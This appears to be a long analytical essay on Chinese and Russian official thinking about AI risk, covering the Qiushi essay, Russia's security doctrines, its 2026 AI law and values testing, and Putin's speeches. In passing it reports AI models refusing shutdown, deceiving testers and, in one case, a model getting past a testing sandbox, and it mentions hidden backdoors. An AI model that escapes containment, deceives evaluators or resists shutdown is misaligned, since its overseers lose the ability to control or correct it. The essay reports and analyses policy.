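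*Qiushi* printed the name Qing Yuan (青原) without a post or an institution. This suggests a pen name, perhaps for a group of writers, and leaves the essay's authority uncertain. If the name belongs to the journal's editors or to officials who work with them, the essay is close to an institutional statement. If it belongs to an individual scholar, the essay shows mainly that the editors considered such a warning acceptable. Even that would matter, because *Qiushi* is the Party's main theoretical journal and its editors would have deliberately allowed a contributor to raise the survival of humanity.

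On 27 November, the journal's website published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, which reprints the essay's recommendations almost word for word and links to the original. It leaves out the essay's whole analysis of challenges, including the passage on human survival and the parts about deepfakes and inequality between countries. The missing passage therefore does not necessarily mean that the editors had second thoughts about it. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to promote the recommendations, which they presumably considered the more important half.

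Those recommendations are surprisingly mild. Qing Yuan proposes four lines of work:

- Develop and share tools for finding risks, tracing vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, so that regulators can keep pace with the technology.
- Build flexible rules that respect each country's right to choose its own model, leave room for industry to experiment, and set safety "red lines" that nobody may cross.
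- Help developing countries with computing power, training and affordable applications, and narrow disagreements about ethics through long-term dialogue.
- Begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and everyday public services.

None of these is designed for an AI with goals of its own, except perhaps the red lines, and Qing Yuan doesn't specify where those should run. Qing Yuan also recommends shaping AI's values with "the common values of all humanity" (全人类共同价值). This probably meant that no single culture should decide what AI models believe, and not that AI needs alignment, the effort to make it pursue the aims that people intend. The surrounding sentences are about understanding between civilisations, and the phrase is common in Xi's diplomacy.

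The last recommendation fits the warning least well, because disaster relief seems an odd place to start if frontier models are already escaping their constraints. Qing Yuan argues that rivalry between the major powers makes agreement on the hard subjects impossible for now, and that small successes could build trust. This is a reasonable view of diplomacy, but it assumes there is time. Qing Yuan also complains elsewhere in the essay that international standards often take years to negotiate, while the technology changes from day to day.

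Much of the essay is about fairness between rich and poor countries. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. It also condemns unnamed countries for export controls, exclusive clubs and stretching the concept of national security to cover AI, though the Party whose journal published the essay counts AI among its own twenty fields of national security. The warning about extinction serves a broader case for Chinese-backed institutions, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026.

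### How readers took it

*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. His claim depends on the outlet as much as on the words. The regulator's website had already published a reference to human survival, but it was in a commentary on a technical framework, which reaches specialists, while officials throughout the Party read *Qiushi*. On those terms, Sheehan's judgement is sound whether or not the essay is a statement of policy.

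Chinese readers disagree about what Qing Yuan meant by 智能爆发. Some take it to mean an intelligence explosion as English-language debates use the term, which is the runaway self-improvement that Wen Gao's paper warned about. Others read it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", since 爆发 can describe the outbreak of an epidemic or any sudden surge. On this reading, Qing Yuan may have meant only a period of very fast progress. That would weaken the link to a particular theory of how AI escapes control, but the sentence would still be a warning because it goes on to mention unexpected goals and human survival.

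jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and points out that it never calls for slowing down. Both cautions are reasonable. The leadership had made no comparable statement, and Qing Yuan explicitly wants room for industrial experiments.

The post also suggests why the warning may have had little effect on Chinese companies. Their leaders increasingly expect AI that can match people, but seem not to expect AI that far surpasses them. They discuss self-improvement as a goal: Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The committee that drafted version 3.0 had asked for vigilance about the same process two months before the essay appeared, but a company that sees it as ordinary engineering will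 find it hard to be vigilant.

### The response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes Beijing's reaction as cool. The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid owned by the *People's Daily*, was openly hostile to Anthropic's calls. A Straits Times headline summarized its charge that calls to slow AI were a "Cold War" tactic.

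On this view, the danger is to China's development and comes from American rivals. Thorbecke describes the same suspicion more widely in Beijing, which has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic sells the most capable models on the market and a pause at the current frontier would leave American companies ahead.

The *Global Times* had sounded quite different a month earlier, when the question came from Xi. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a Global Times press release for foreign readers, opens with the questions of how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. It then praises Xi's speech in Shanghai. The newspaper objected to an American company using worry about thinking machines to ask for a slowdown,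 but apparently not to the worry itself.

*Qiushi* is the more authoritative of the two publications and the better guide to what Party intellectuals may say about the danger. The two differ less on how to respond than their tone suggests. Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival, then attacks export controls and argues for leaving room to innovate. A Chinese official could agree with the whole essay and still reject Amodei's proposal.

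Fear of foreign control helps to explain this. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted in The News International, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" and thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms. Version 3.0 lists a cut-off of foreign chips and software among AI's inherent risks, a few pages after it mentions models that refuse to shut down. A slowdown might reduce the danger from such models, but a country that is behind and depends on foreign suppliers would worry about remaining vulnerable to a cut-off.

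According to Channel NewsAsia's version of the Reuters report, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". The framework and the agent guidelines support this, since both assume that better tests, clearer duties and faster responses will be enough. Some in the industry doubt that the danger has reached China at all. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and suggested that its developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". But in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had already got past a British testing sandbox.

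## Sovereignty, stability and values in Russian strategy

Russian doctrine has no single equivalent of China's "political security", a defined term that Chinese officials can use to connect AI with the survival of the regime. Russian officials refer instead to the "constitutional order", political and social stability, sovereignty and traditional values, none of which names a party or a leader. To make the same connection, they have to combine several of these looser terms, and readers have to judge what the combination covers.

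### Three decrees on security and values

Most of the relevant ideas are in three documents that Vladimir Putin approved by decree.

| Document | What is in danger | What threatens it from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Information Security Doctrine, December 2016 | Infrastructure, stable state institutions, sovereignty in the information space, traditional values | Hacking, dependence on foreign technology, psychological influence |
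| National Security Strategy, July 2021 | Constitutional order, sovereignty, territory, political and social stability, traditional values | Western pressure, attempts to cause unrest, the "Westernisation" of culture |
| Policy on traditional values, November 2022 | A list of values that includes patriotism, strong families and historical memory | "Destructive ideology" from the United States, other unfriendly states, foreign companies and non-profits |

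The threats in Russia's 2016 information security doctrine range from foreign hacking to the erosion of "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to SecurityWeek. Kamusella (2026) explains in *The Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* that the Russian term "information security" covers political stability, public consciousness and the state's own account of events. He traces this partly to the first Chechen war (1994 to 1996), when independent and foreign journalists exposed military failures and civilian deaths. Many officials concluded that Russia had lost the "information war" despite its far stronger army, and they came to see what citizens think as a security matter in its own right.

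Officials could object to foreign chatbots using concepts already in this doctrine, both because foreign companies control the chatbots and because the chatbots discuss politics with Russians.

Russia is preparing to replace the doctrine. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The kremlin Is Preparing a New Doctrine of Digital Control* (2026) reports that the new version will treat Western digital technology as a systemic threat and extend state oversight to AI. Kyiv has an obvious interest in making Moscow look repressive, but the claim about Western technology is consistent with remarks by Dmitry Gribkov, an aide to the secretary of Russia's Security Council. According to the Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia's digital sovereignty doctrine*, he told a 2026 conference that Western phones, email services and satellite internet are used for "destructive" influence on Russia. The institute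 writes as if the new version already existed, but Kamusella, whose account runs to 21 August 2026, still treats the 2016 text as current.

The 2021 strategy is due for revision in 2027. Russian law requires the Security Council to revise it every six years, as Rodkiewicz and Żochowski (2021) explain in *Wróg z Zachodu. Nowa rosyjska strategia bezpieczeństwa*. They count nine priorities in the strategy, with state and public security, information security and the protection of traditional values as separate items.

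The strategy's first article roughly parallels the "root" in Xi's formula. According to the Baku Research Institute's *Russia's New National Security Strategy*, it makes independent policy, "sovereign statehood" and the values behind that statehood the foundation of national security. But the Chinese definition allows for only one ruling party, while a country can remain sovereign under many governments. The strategy's aims for state and public security are closer to the Chinese idea. In *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021), they include protecting the constitutional order and strengthening political and social stability, alongside sovereignty and territorial integrity.

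The decree on values came a year later, during the full-scale war in Ukraine. It expanded a phrase from the earlier documents into a list of values, including human rights, mercy, collectivism and service to the Fatherland. The 2026 law on AI uses the same phrase, so the idea remains part of policy.

### Why the decrees name no party

The Soviet constitution of 1977 called the Communist Party the "leading and guiding force" of society until deputies removed the clause in 1990. The 1993 Russian constitution recognises a multiparty system and forbids an official state ideology, so a decree that protected the rule of United Russia, the party that dominates parliament, would contradict it.

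Putin would also gain little from such a decree. He ran for president as an independent in 2018 and 2024, and his authority depends much less on United Russia than Xi's does on the Communist Party. If United Russia collapsed, the Kremlin could probably build another party. Russia bans a state ideology, but the list of traditional values is a partial substitute because it lets officials defend a set of beliefs without calling it an ideology.

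### Do these terms protect the leadership?

Kamusella writes that scholars typically treat the information doctrine as part of a wider framework of regime security. He cites an analysis in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, names the Russian protests of 2011 and 2012 and the Arab Spring as important reasons for the Kremlin's worry about digital mobilisation. The Russian protesters, who were angry about a rigged parliamentary election and Putin's return to the presidency, threatened the country's leaders but not its borders.

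Officials have also used the vocabulary against domestic opponents. In 2021 Moscow prosecutors asked a court to ban Alexei Navalny's organisations as extremist, and accused them of working to change the foundations of the constitutional order through a "colour revolution". Navalny's movement wanted to win elections, which on paper would have replaced the president and left the constitutional order intact, but prosecutors treated a serious attempt to replace Putin as an attack on that order. The 2020 constitutional amendments allowed Putin to run for two more terms, which makes his rule even harder to separate from the constitutional order.

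One argument against this reading is that the documents cover much else. Dependence on foreign technology would trouble any government in Moscow, including a democratic one, and sanctions have shown that the weakness is real. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), in *Russia's National Security Strategy* (2021), found that the strategy gives most importance to threats from Western countries and to unfavourable social and demographic trends. A low birth rate is unlikely to threaten Putin's presidency. Galeotti (2021), in *New National Security Strategy Is a Paranoid's Charter*, harshly criticises the document, but the fear he describes, of "the very processes reshaping the modern world", is broader than a fear of losing office.

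Kamusella cautions that the doctrine states official views, and that a later measure consistent with it did not necessarily result from it.

The regime-security reading is persuasive for "stability" and "constitutional order", because officials have used these terms against Putin's rivals. It is weaker for sovereignty and weakest for demography or infrastructure. A Russian warning that AI endangers sovereignty therefore shouldn't be read as a warning that it endangers the president, though a warning about the constitutional order would come much closer to one.

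### Risk in the national AI strategy

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019 with the decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). The strategy aims to speed up AI development, support research and make data and computing power easier to obtain. It defines AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including self-learning, and gets results at least comparable to a person's on specific tasks.

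Two of its principles are especially relevant. Under "safety", nobody may deliberately use AI to harm people or organisations, and developers and users should prevent and minimise other bad consequences. The first part covers misuse, while the second is broad enough to include both a system that escapes control and a faulty medical scanner. Under "technological sovereignty", Russia should reach the necessary level of self-reliance, mainly by preferring domestic technology.

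The strategy also discusses "universal (strong)" AI, which could think, interact and adapt as a human does. It describes creating such AI as a hard scientific problem whose solution might bring benefits and "negative consequences". The strategy appeared five years before the first Chinese safety framework raised the possibility of AI that seeks power. But it attributes the harm to the social and technological changes that accompany AI, and does not describe a machine that disobeys or identify the state or its leaders as the likely victims.

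The February 2024 revision of the strategy added a definition of large foundation models, with a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It also introduced "trusted" AI technologies, which meet security standards and cannot harm people, violate their rights or damage the interests of society and the state. No current developer could guarantee that its technology meets this definition. The definition does include the state among those protected, but alongside people and society, and the threat could be anything from a biased algorithm to a sabotaged one. Officials have since proposed a strategy that runs to 2036.

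The voluntary *Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sberbank, Yandex and other Russian companies signed in 2021 with government support, addresses loss of control more directly. Under its clause on "recursive self-improvement", developers should cooperate to find out how someone might create strong AI and to prevent the threats it may carry, and the state should control the use of such technology. The signatories evidently considered strong AI dangerous enough to need government supervision, but the clause does not say whom it might endanger. Their choice of state control suggests that they worried more about private actors having strong AI than about whether a government could control it.

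### The 2026 law on AI

Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026, after the bill had been narrowed considerably. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, reports that the initial version covered the whole AI market and divided liability among developers, operators and others, while the adopted one regulates only large foundation models and drops the detailed liability rules. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a presidential council on civil law had criticised the original, and describes the result mainly as an incentive for developers. The adopted law also omits compulsory labels for AI-generated content, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

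What remains is largely a law about foreign control. It creates two privileged categories of model, whose rules take effect on 1 March 2027.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the developer | The Russian state, or Russian citizens without a second citizenship | The same |
| Where the model answers users and stores data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
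| Agreement with Russian law and traditional values | Official confirmation | Official confirmation |
| Who builds it | A Russian company at every stage, which must be able to reproduce the training | A Russian company sets the essential features |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed if open-source |

Only these models can receive state support or run on critical infrastructure, according to www1.ru, and the government may make their use compulsory in some areas. It is doubtful that Russia has a sovereign model to support. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all the country's major models are built on foreign ones. That would explain why lawmakers created the easier category.

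The radio station Govorit Moskva, in *Президент России подписал базовый закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), lists the aims of Russia's basic AI law as faster development, technological independence for the state, security for individuals and society, more efficient government and an innovative economy. The list does not include the constitutional order.

Russian lawmakers defined AI as including the ability to improve its own functions independently, with results that may exceed those of human intellectual work, according to the Moscow news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). China's latest safety framework, by contrast, calls for vigilance about self-improvement. The Russian lawmakers also defined a large foundation model as one that works towards goals set by a person. A model with its own goals would fit that definition badly. The drafters probably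 didn't intend to take a position on loss of control, but because their definition assumes human direction, they had no occasion to consider what happens when that direction fails.

Developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep enough documentation for others to assess their safety. Regulators could eventually use these duties to demand shutdown tests. Neither Pepeliaev Group's guide nor the State Duma's account, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), mentions such tests, or systems that escape human control. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the law a framework law and promised that deputies would return to its main provisions by the end of the year.

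The Moscow agency also reports that separate laws and presidential acts may set special rules for defence, state security, covert police work, public order and the fight against extremism. These uses are the most likely to affect Putin's opponents, and are among those where a disobedient system would do the most damage. The general law therefore gives little indication of how the security services will manage either risk.

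### Testing models for traditional values

The law leaves the government to decide how officials will confirm that a model agrees with traditional values. Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026) reported in August that laboratories would test the models, while the digital ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and FSTEC, an agency that protects state information, would write the criteria. The FSB is Russia's domestic security service and would not normally help to assess moral values, so its involvement suggests that officials see the test partly as protection against hostile influence.

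The test is voluntary, unlike the filing that China requires of public chatbots. According to the business radio station's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), a favourable report can lead to state support and government contracts, so a company that wants neither can skip the test. But companies may have little choice if the government requires many customers to use approved models, as the law allows.

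In October Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the presidential directorate for information technology, told a conference that officials were drafting the detailed rules for deciding which technologies count as national and sovereign, partly by whether they agree with cultural and spiritual values. The state newspaper reported her remarks in *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The ministry had published a draft by 30 November, when the exiled television channel TV Rain reported on it in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026).

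Writing the questions will be difficult because the Russian values are broad and can conflict, whereas China's standard begins with fairly concrete offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Suppose a soldier asks a chatbot whether to obey an order that he believes is criminal. Service to the Fatherland might support a different answer from humanism and human rights. Examiners would have to choose between these values, and their choice would reveal more about official priorities than the list does.

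Yandex, one of Russia's two leading AI developers, has offered the government a concept for a set of test questions and model answers. The opinion site APN, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports this in *Яндекс представил бенчмарк для проверки ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) and is contemptuous of the effort. Its editors argue that further training cannot remove the attitudes of the underlying foreign model and only makes them harder for users to reach. They also suspect that the law exists largely to protect Yandex and Sberbank from competition. APN is weak evidence on where the Russian models came from, because it relies on unnamed specialists. Its argument about training deserves more attention, because a national model may legally contain foreign components. Such a model could pass a values test and still give a foreign-sounding answer to a question the examiners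 had not anticipated.

Kamusella expects the law to extend information security from networks and content to "sovereign model behavior". Officials do seem to want this, and a voluntary test with criteria still in draft is an early step towards it.

### Political refusals before the law

Russian chatbots were avoiding politics well before anyone proposed the test. The 2025 study *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. GigaChat and YandexGPT frequently refused to answer in Russian. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from answers that omitted important facts, and concluded that companies mostly tailor censorship to their domestic audience.

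A law that Putin signed a year later cannot have caused these refusals. Russia's wartime censorship laws are a likelier cause, since they punish "false" information about the armed forces and give any company a reason to stop its chatbot from discussing the subject. As with the Chinese models, training data and ordinary commercial caution may also contribute.

A refusal is also weaker evidence of doctrine than a scripted answer. A chatbot that declines to discuss any politician, friendly or hostile, protects its owner from prosecution. One that praised the president whenever a user asked about him would be better evidence that the company was protecting the leadership. The values test could push Russian developers from refusals towards praise, because examiners who want a model to express patriotism are unlikely to be satisfied with a refusal.

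### Security officials on AI

The public institutions that Putin has created for AI focus mostly on growth. In February 2026 he established a presidential commission on AI, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Its stated purpose is to improve policy on developing AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and public administration, with no mention of security.

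On 10 July, two days after the Duma passed the AI law, Putin met the permanent members of the Security Council, who include the heads of the main security services, to discuss threats to Russia's information security from the creation and use of new information technologies. RIA Novosti's report, *Путин обсудил с членами Совбеза угрозы информационной безопасности* (2026), gives the topic but does not mention AI. It is hard to believe that a discussion of new information technologies in mid-2026 left AI out. A Russian official who thought that an uncontrollable system could threaten the president would probably say so at such a meeting. But the discussion was private, so the report is poor evidence of whether anyone did.

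The Parliamentary Assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, has issued recommendations that mention both AI and national security in their full title. *Рекомендации для государств – членов ОДКБ* recommends common principles for laws on AI and robotics "in order to ensure national security". Such recommendations don't bind Russia, and "national security" in Russian usage is a broad term that covers both missiles and birth rates.

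Gribkov's complaint about Western phones and satellites is the most specific warning from a Security Council official. He blames the foreign companies behind the technology, so a Russian-built replacement would answer his objection even if nobody in Russia fully understood how it worked.

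## What Putin has said about AI

Vladimir Putin has made most of his major statements on AI at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by Sber, a state-controlled bank. Sber also owns GigaChat, so it profits when Putin urges Russians to use domestic models. Before the 2024 session, German Gref, who heads the bank, accompanied Putin round an exhibition with a GigaChat stand (President of Russia, *AI Journey international conference*, 2024). The audience is mostly developers, officials and foreign guests, who expect to hear about growth and investment.

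### Ruling the world

On 1 September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would rule the world. He added that nobody should gain a monopoly, and promised that if Russia took the lead it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. Worry about coming second explains the remark at least as well as the ambition that foreign readers often saw in it. In May 2019, a few months before he approved the national AI strategy, he said that whoever had a monopoly on AI would rule the world.

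In both versions the AI does what its owners want, and the problem for Russia is that those owners may be foreign. Putin's complaint was more specific by November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) summarises an AI Journey speech in which he called the dominant Western models "xenophobic", accused them of "cancelling" Russian culture, and said he wanted Russian models rooted in the country's traditional culture. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that he also accused some Western search systems of ignoring the Russian language and promised a much more ambitious AI strategy. He approved that strategy three months later. GZERO Media reports that he would not accept the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign technology in Russia.

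A model trained mainly on English text will probably be less informative about Russian literature than a Russian reader would like. This can happen without hostility from anyone, though Putin described it as if somebody had decided to leave Russia out.

Three weeks later, on 14 December 2023, a student used AI to appear as Putin's double during Putin's televised question session. The student asked whether Putin had many doubles and what he thought of AI's dangers. Putin hesitated, then said that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that person would be Putin himself. This is the only well-known exchange about AI that concerned Putin personally, and he treated it mostly as a joke.

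### The Carlson interview and the race for strong AI

In February 2024 the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Putin about the power of AI. Putin's reply is the closest he has come to the argument many AI safety researchers make. According to the Kremlin's transcript, he said that nobody could stop research in AI or genetics, just as nobody could once have stopped the use of gunpowder. But he added that nuclear states had begun to negotiate when they realised that careless use of their weapons could wipe out humanity. When people understood that uncontrolled development of AI or genetics was a similar threat, he said, the time would come for an international agreement to regulate it.

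In this answer, Putin described a danger to humanity from the development of the technology itself, rather than from a foreign company or a hostile army. However, he would postpone a remedy until people recognise the threat, and he did not say what would count as recognition. He also discussed AI alongside genetically engineered soldiers and Elon Musk's brain implants, which suggests a general unease about new technology more than a considered view of systems that escape control. He used "uncontrolled" to describe the research, which could mean only that the research is unregulated.

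That December he told the AI Journey conference that Russia must take part on equal terms in the global race to create strong AI, the human-like kind whose "negative consequences" his strategy mentions. This can be reconciled with his admiration for nuclear agreements. Those were made between countries that already had the bomb, so a leader who expects a similar treaty on AI would want his country to have something to bargain with before negotiations begin. This would not reassure anyone worried about loss of control, because countries would race to build strong AI before agreeing on rules for it.

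### From monopoly to dependence

At AI Journey on 19 November 2025, Putin was more concerned about Russia's own position than about who would rule the world. Sputnik (2025), a state news agency for foreign audiences, quoted him as saying, "We cannot permit a critical dependence on systems controlled by others." He called this a matter of state, technological and even "value-based" sovereignty. TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* reports that he said countries, as well as the largest companies, were competing to have their own language models.

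Putin also warned about relying too heavily on AI in areas such as education. Asked the next day about the president's own habits, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Putin does not use AI in his work (TASS, *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*).

The demand for independence became more practical in April 2026, when Putin met officials and leading technology companies in the Kremlin. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he wanted the "most sovereign" products possible, developed and trained entirely inside Russia, and the meeting linked AI to national defence. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) puts more emphasis on the economy and competitiveness. Putin ordered a national plan to bring AI into every main field by 2030, including energy, education and government, and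 insisted that regulation should not slow the technology.

He sounded more anxious on 1 October, when he warned the Valdai Discussion Club, a Moscow forum that brings foreign scholars together with Russian leaders, against the uncontrolled introduction of AI into areas that matter for people's moral development. SecurityLab's *Тупиковый, мрачный и антигуманный* (2026) reports that he cited experts who fear AI could become another attempt to make everyone the same, through algorithms that "somebody" has tuned. He called the result "digital totalitarianism" and predicted it would be as bleak and inhumane as the totalitarian societies of the past.

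Putin has warned about people who use AI to dominate others. *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that the algorithms would serve the interests of particular people. Putin describes the victims as people who lose their individuality. The warning is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a government that tests chatbots for approved values, and Russian officials were drafting rules for such a test at the time.

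According to the same account, Putin also said that nobody could stop technical progress but that people had to be aware of its consequences, including in the military field. He then mentioned a recorded case of AI making a decision itself. That remark is much closer to loss of control than anything about tuned algorithms. But an autonomous weapon that picks a target within its orders also makes a decision itself, so the remark doesn't have to mean that a system disobeyed.

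### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin returned to AI Journey on 26 November 2026, with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, as a guest. He began by revising his most famous statement on AI. According to *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, a report by the Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı, he recalled saying about ten years earlier that the country that took the lead in AI would rule the world. He said the situation had since changed radically and that owning the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development. *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business news outlet RBC, reports that he now says success depends on people and autonomous systems working well together.

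Putin seems to have given up the idea that having the best model decides who wins the AI race. This revision is convenient for a country that has fallen behind, since Russian developers build most of their large models on foreign ones, but it may also be partly right. Speaking at a conference run by a bank, Putin pointed out that the most advanced models are increasingly expensive, that electricity shortages hold countries back, and that nobody can guarantee a commercial return. He also warned the banks that lend to such projects. A year earlier he had called the same technology key and strategic, and he still wants Russian models.

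He also proposed an updated national AI strategy to 2036. HSE, a Moscow university with its own AI research centre, gives the current strategy's end date as 2030, so the proposal would extend it by six years. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), however, describes the current strategy as already running to 2036.

The choice of 2036 probably reflects the government's planning calendar. Putin's 2024 decree on national development goals uses the same horizon, and officials have since made plans up to 2036 in many fields. People may still speculate about the date, because 2036 is also the year when Putin would finish the last presidential term that the amended constitution allows him.

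Much of the speech was about growth. Putin expects AI agents to take part in public and business life and to form an "agent economy". He said they have started to replace junior staff in many fields and will replace middle-level staff in the foreseeable future. He presented this as help for a country short of workers. He asked for new data centres, better power grids, and large and small nuclear plants to supply them. RIA Novosti's *ИИ призван работать на личностное развитие человека* (2026) adds the theme that AI should serve people's personal development.

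### Five dangers and their remedies

In the speech, Putin warned of five dangers. He did not link every remedy to a particular danger, so some pairings in the table are inferences from what each measure could fix.

| Danger | Who or what causes the harm | What is in danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign shutdown | Outsiders who cut off a service | Companies and the wider economy | Domestic models, data centres and power supply |
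| Covert use | Outsiders who secretly use a program for their own ends | Russia's interests | Russian requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of domestic models |
| Influence on values | Models trained on foreign values | The thinking of millions of people | More Russian training data, and a choice of models on phones |
| Cyberattack | People who use AI as a tool | The state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business | Stronger protection, without blocking the technology |
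| Agents without human control | Agents with access to data, systems and resources | Nothing specific | Human control over what agents do |

**Foreign shutdown.** Putin said Russia must not end up in a position where outsiders "press a button" and everything stops working. According to *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Kommersant, he reminded the audience that "our partners simply left" and put companies in a difficult position. He presumably meant the Western suppliers that pulled out after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though he left out that the invasion caused their departure. From the Russian point of view, shutdown is the best documented of the five dangers because something like it has already happened.

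The remedies only partly match the danger. New power stations and data centres would make Russia less dependent on foreign computing services, but the data centres would still need advanced chips, which Russia has to import. The button is also mainly a threat when a foreign company runs the model on its own computers, because nobody abroad can switch off an open model that a Russian company has already downloaded.

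Putin called it "no less dangerous" if outsiders secretly start using a program in their own interests. A company would notice a shutdown at once and could look for a replacement, but covert use might continue for years. His warning could cover spying through a chatbot, a hidden backdoor in a model, or software that favours its maker in small ways.

Putin seems to think Russia should write the rules for its own AI models. According to Kommersant's summary and the headline of RT's *Путин: Россия должна сама контролировать безопасность отечественных ИИ-моделей* (2026), he said that Russia itself should "control" the models' safety, quality and behaviour. In RT's direct quotation, however, he says that "we ourselves" need to determine the requirements. The difference matters because a country can set requirements that its models fail to meet. Still, "behaviour" is a notable word for a president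 to use about software, and it could cover anything from a rude answer to an agent that ignores instructions.

Putin has said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly" suggests those values to millions of people and shapes their minds. According to Anadolu, he said this concerns the "sovereignty of our thoughts and values" as well as technological independence. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that developers can train models on Russian values. He also wanted every mobile operating system to offer a choice of models, including Russian ones.

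Unlike the button, this danger remains after a model is downloaded, and further training on Russian data may not remove it. The phone measure is surprisingly mild for a threat to the nation's thinking, since users who are free to choose might keep the foreign chatbot. Putin also instructed the government to prepare further measures, including legal ones, to speed up the use of domestic models, and these could be stricter.

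**Cyberattack.** Putin said that incidents involving AI had increased several times over worldwide, and that specialists call October 2026 "black October" because AI-assisted attacks rose sharply. *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ* (2026), from state television's news service Vesti, reports the phrase but gives no count of the attacks. Putin had held a meeting on cybersecurity in mid-October. In RT's *Путин заявил о выходе киберугроз на новый уровень на фоне гибридной агрессии* (2026), he connects the growing threat to "hybrid aggression" against Russia. In *Путин призвал повысить координацию спецслужб с бизнесом* (2026), from the technology news site CNews, he asks the security services to coordinate more closely with companies.

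In October Putin described cyberattacks as something hostile states do to Russia. In November he spoke of a worldwide trend, and said that AI can multiply people's mistakes and malicious acts as well as their abilities. Mistakes are an important addition because they can cause harm without any enemy being involved. For example, a Russian engineer who gives an AI agent a careless instruction could seriously damage a power grid.

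**Human control of AI agents.** RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reports that Putin called for human control over the actions of AI agents. Four months earlier in Shanghai, Xi had asked for AI to remain under human control. Putin's request is narrower, and in that respect more useful, because it concerns a particular kind of product.

Earlier in the speech, Putin said that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy" (RIA Novosti, *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности*, 2026). He said that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now serve as the brain of agents, which pursue a goal set by a person by planning their work, connecting to other devices, analysing the information stored there, and finding and correcting their own errors.

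That last condition limits his warning. An agent pursuing a goal set by its user can still break rules along the way, as China's latest safety framework describes in detail. Putin did say that AI's access to data, systems and resources could create additional threats, and in this passage he comes closest to blaming AI itself. But he spoke of access that AI has, not of agents that take access without permission, deceive their testers or refuse to shut down. The reports also don't mention any mechanism for human control, such as shutdown tests or a rule that agents ask before they act.

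This remedy is in some tension with the first danger. A person who controls an agent needs a reliable way to stop it, and Putin fears that same kind of off switch in foreign hands. A Russian-built model with a Russian off switch would satisfy him on both points if the switch worked, but making it work is a technical problem that can't be solved by sovereignty alone.

### Protection without excessive bans

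Alongside these warnings, Putin urged regulators to show restraint. He wanted effective protection for the state, infrastructure, citizens and business, but opposed "excessive prohibitions" and attempts to block technologies, which he considered impossible to stop.

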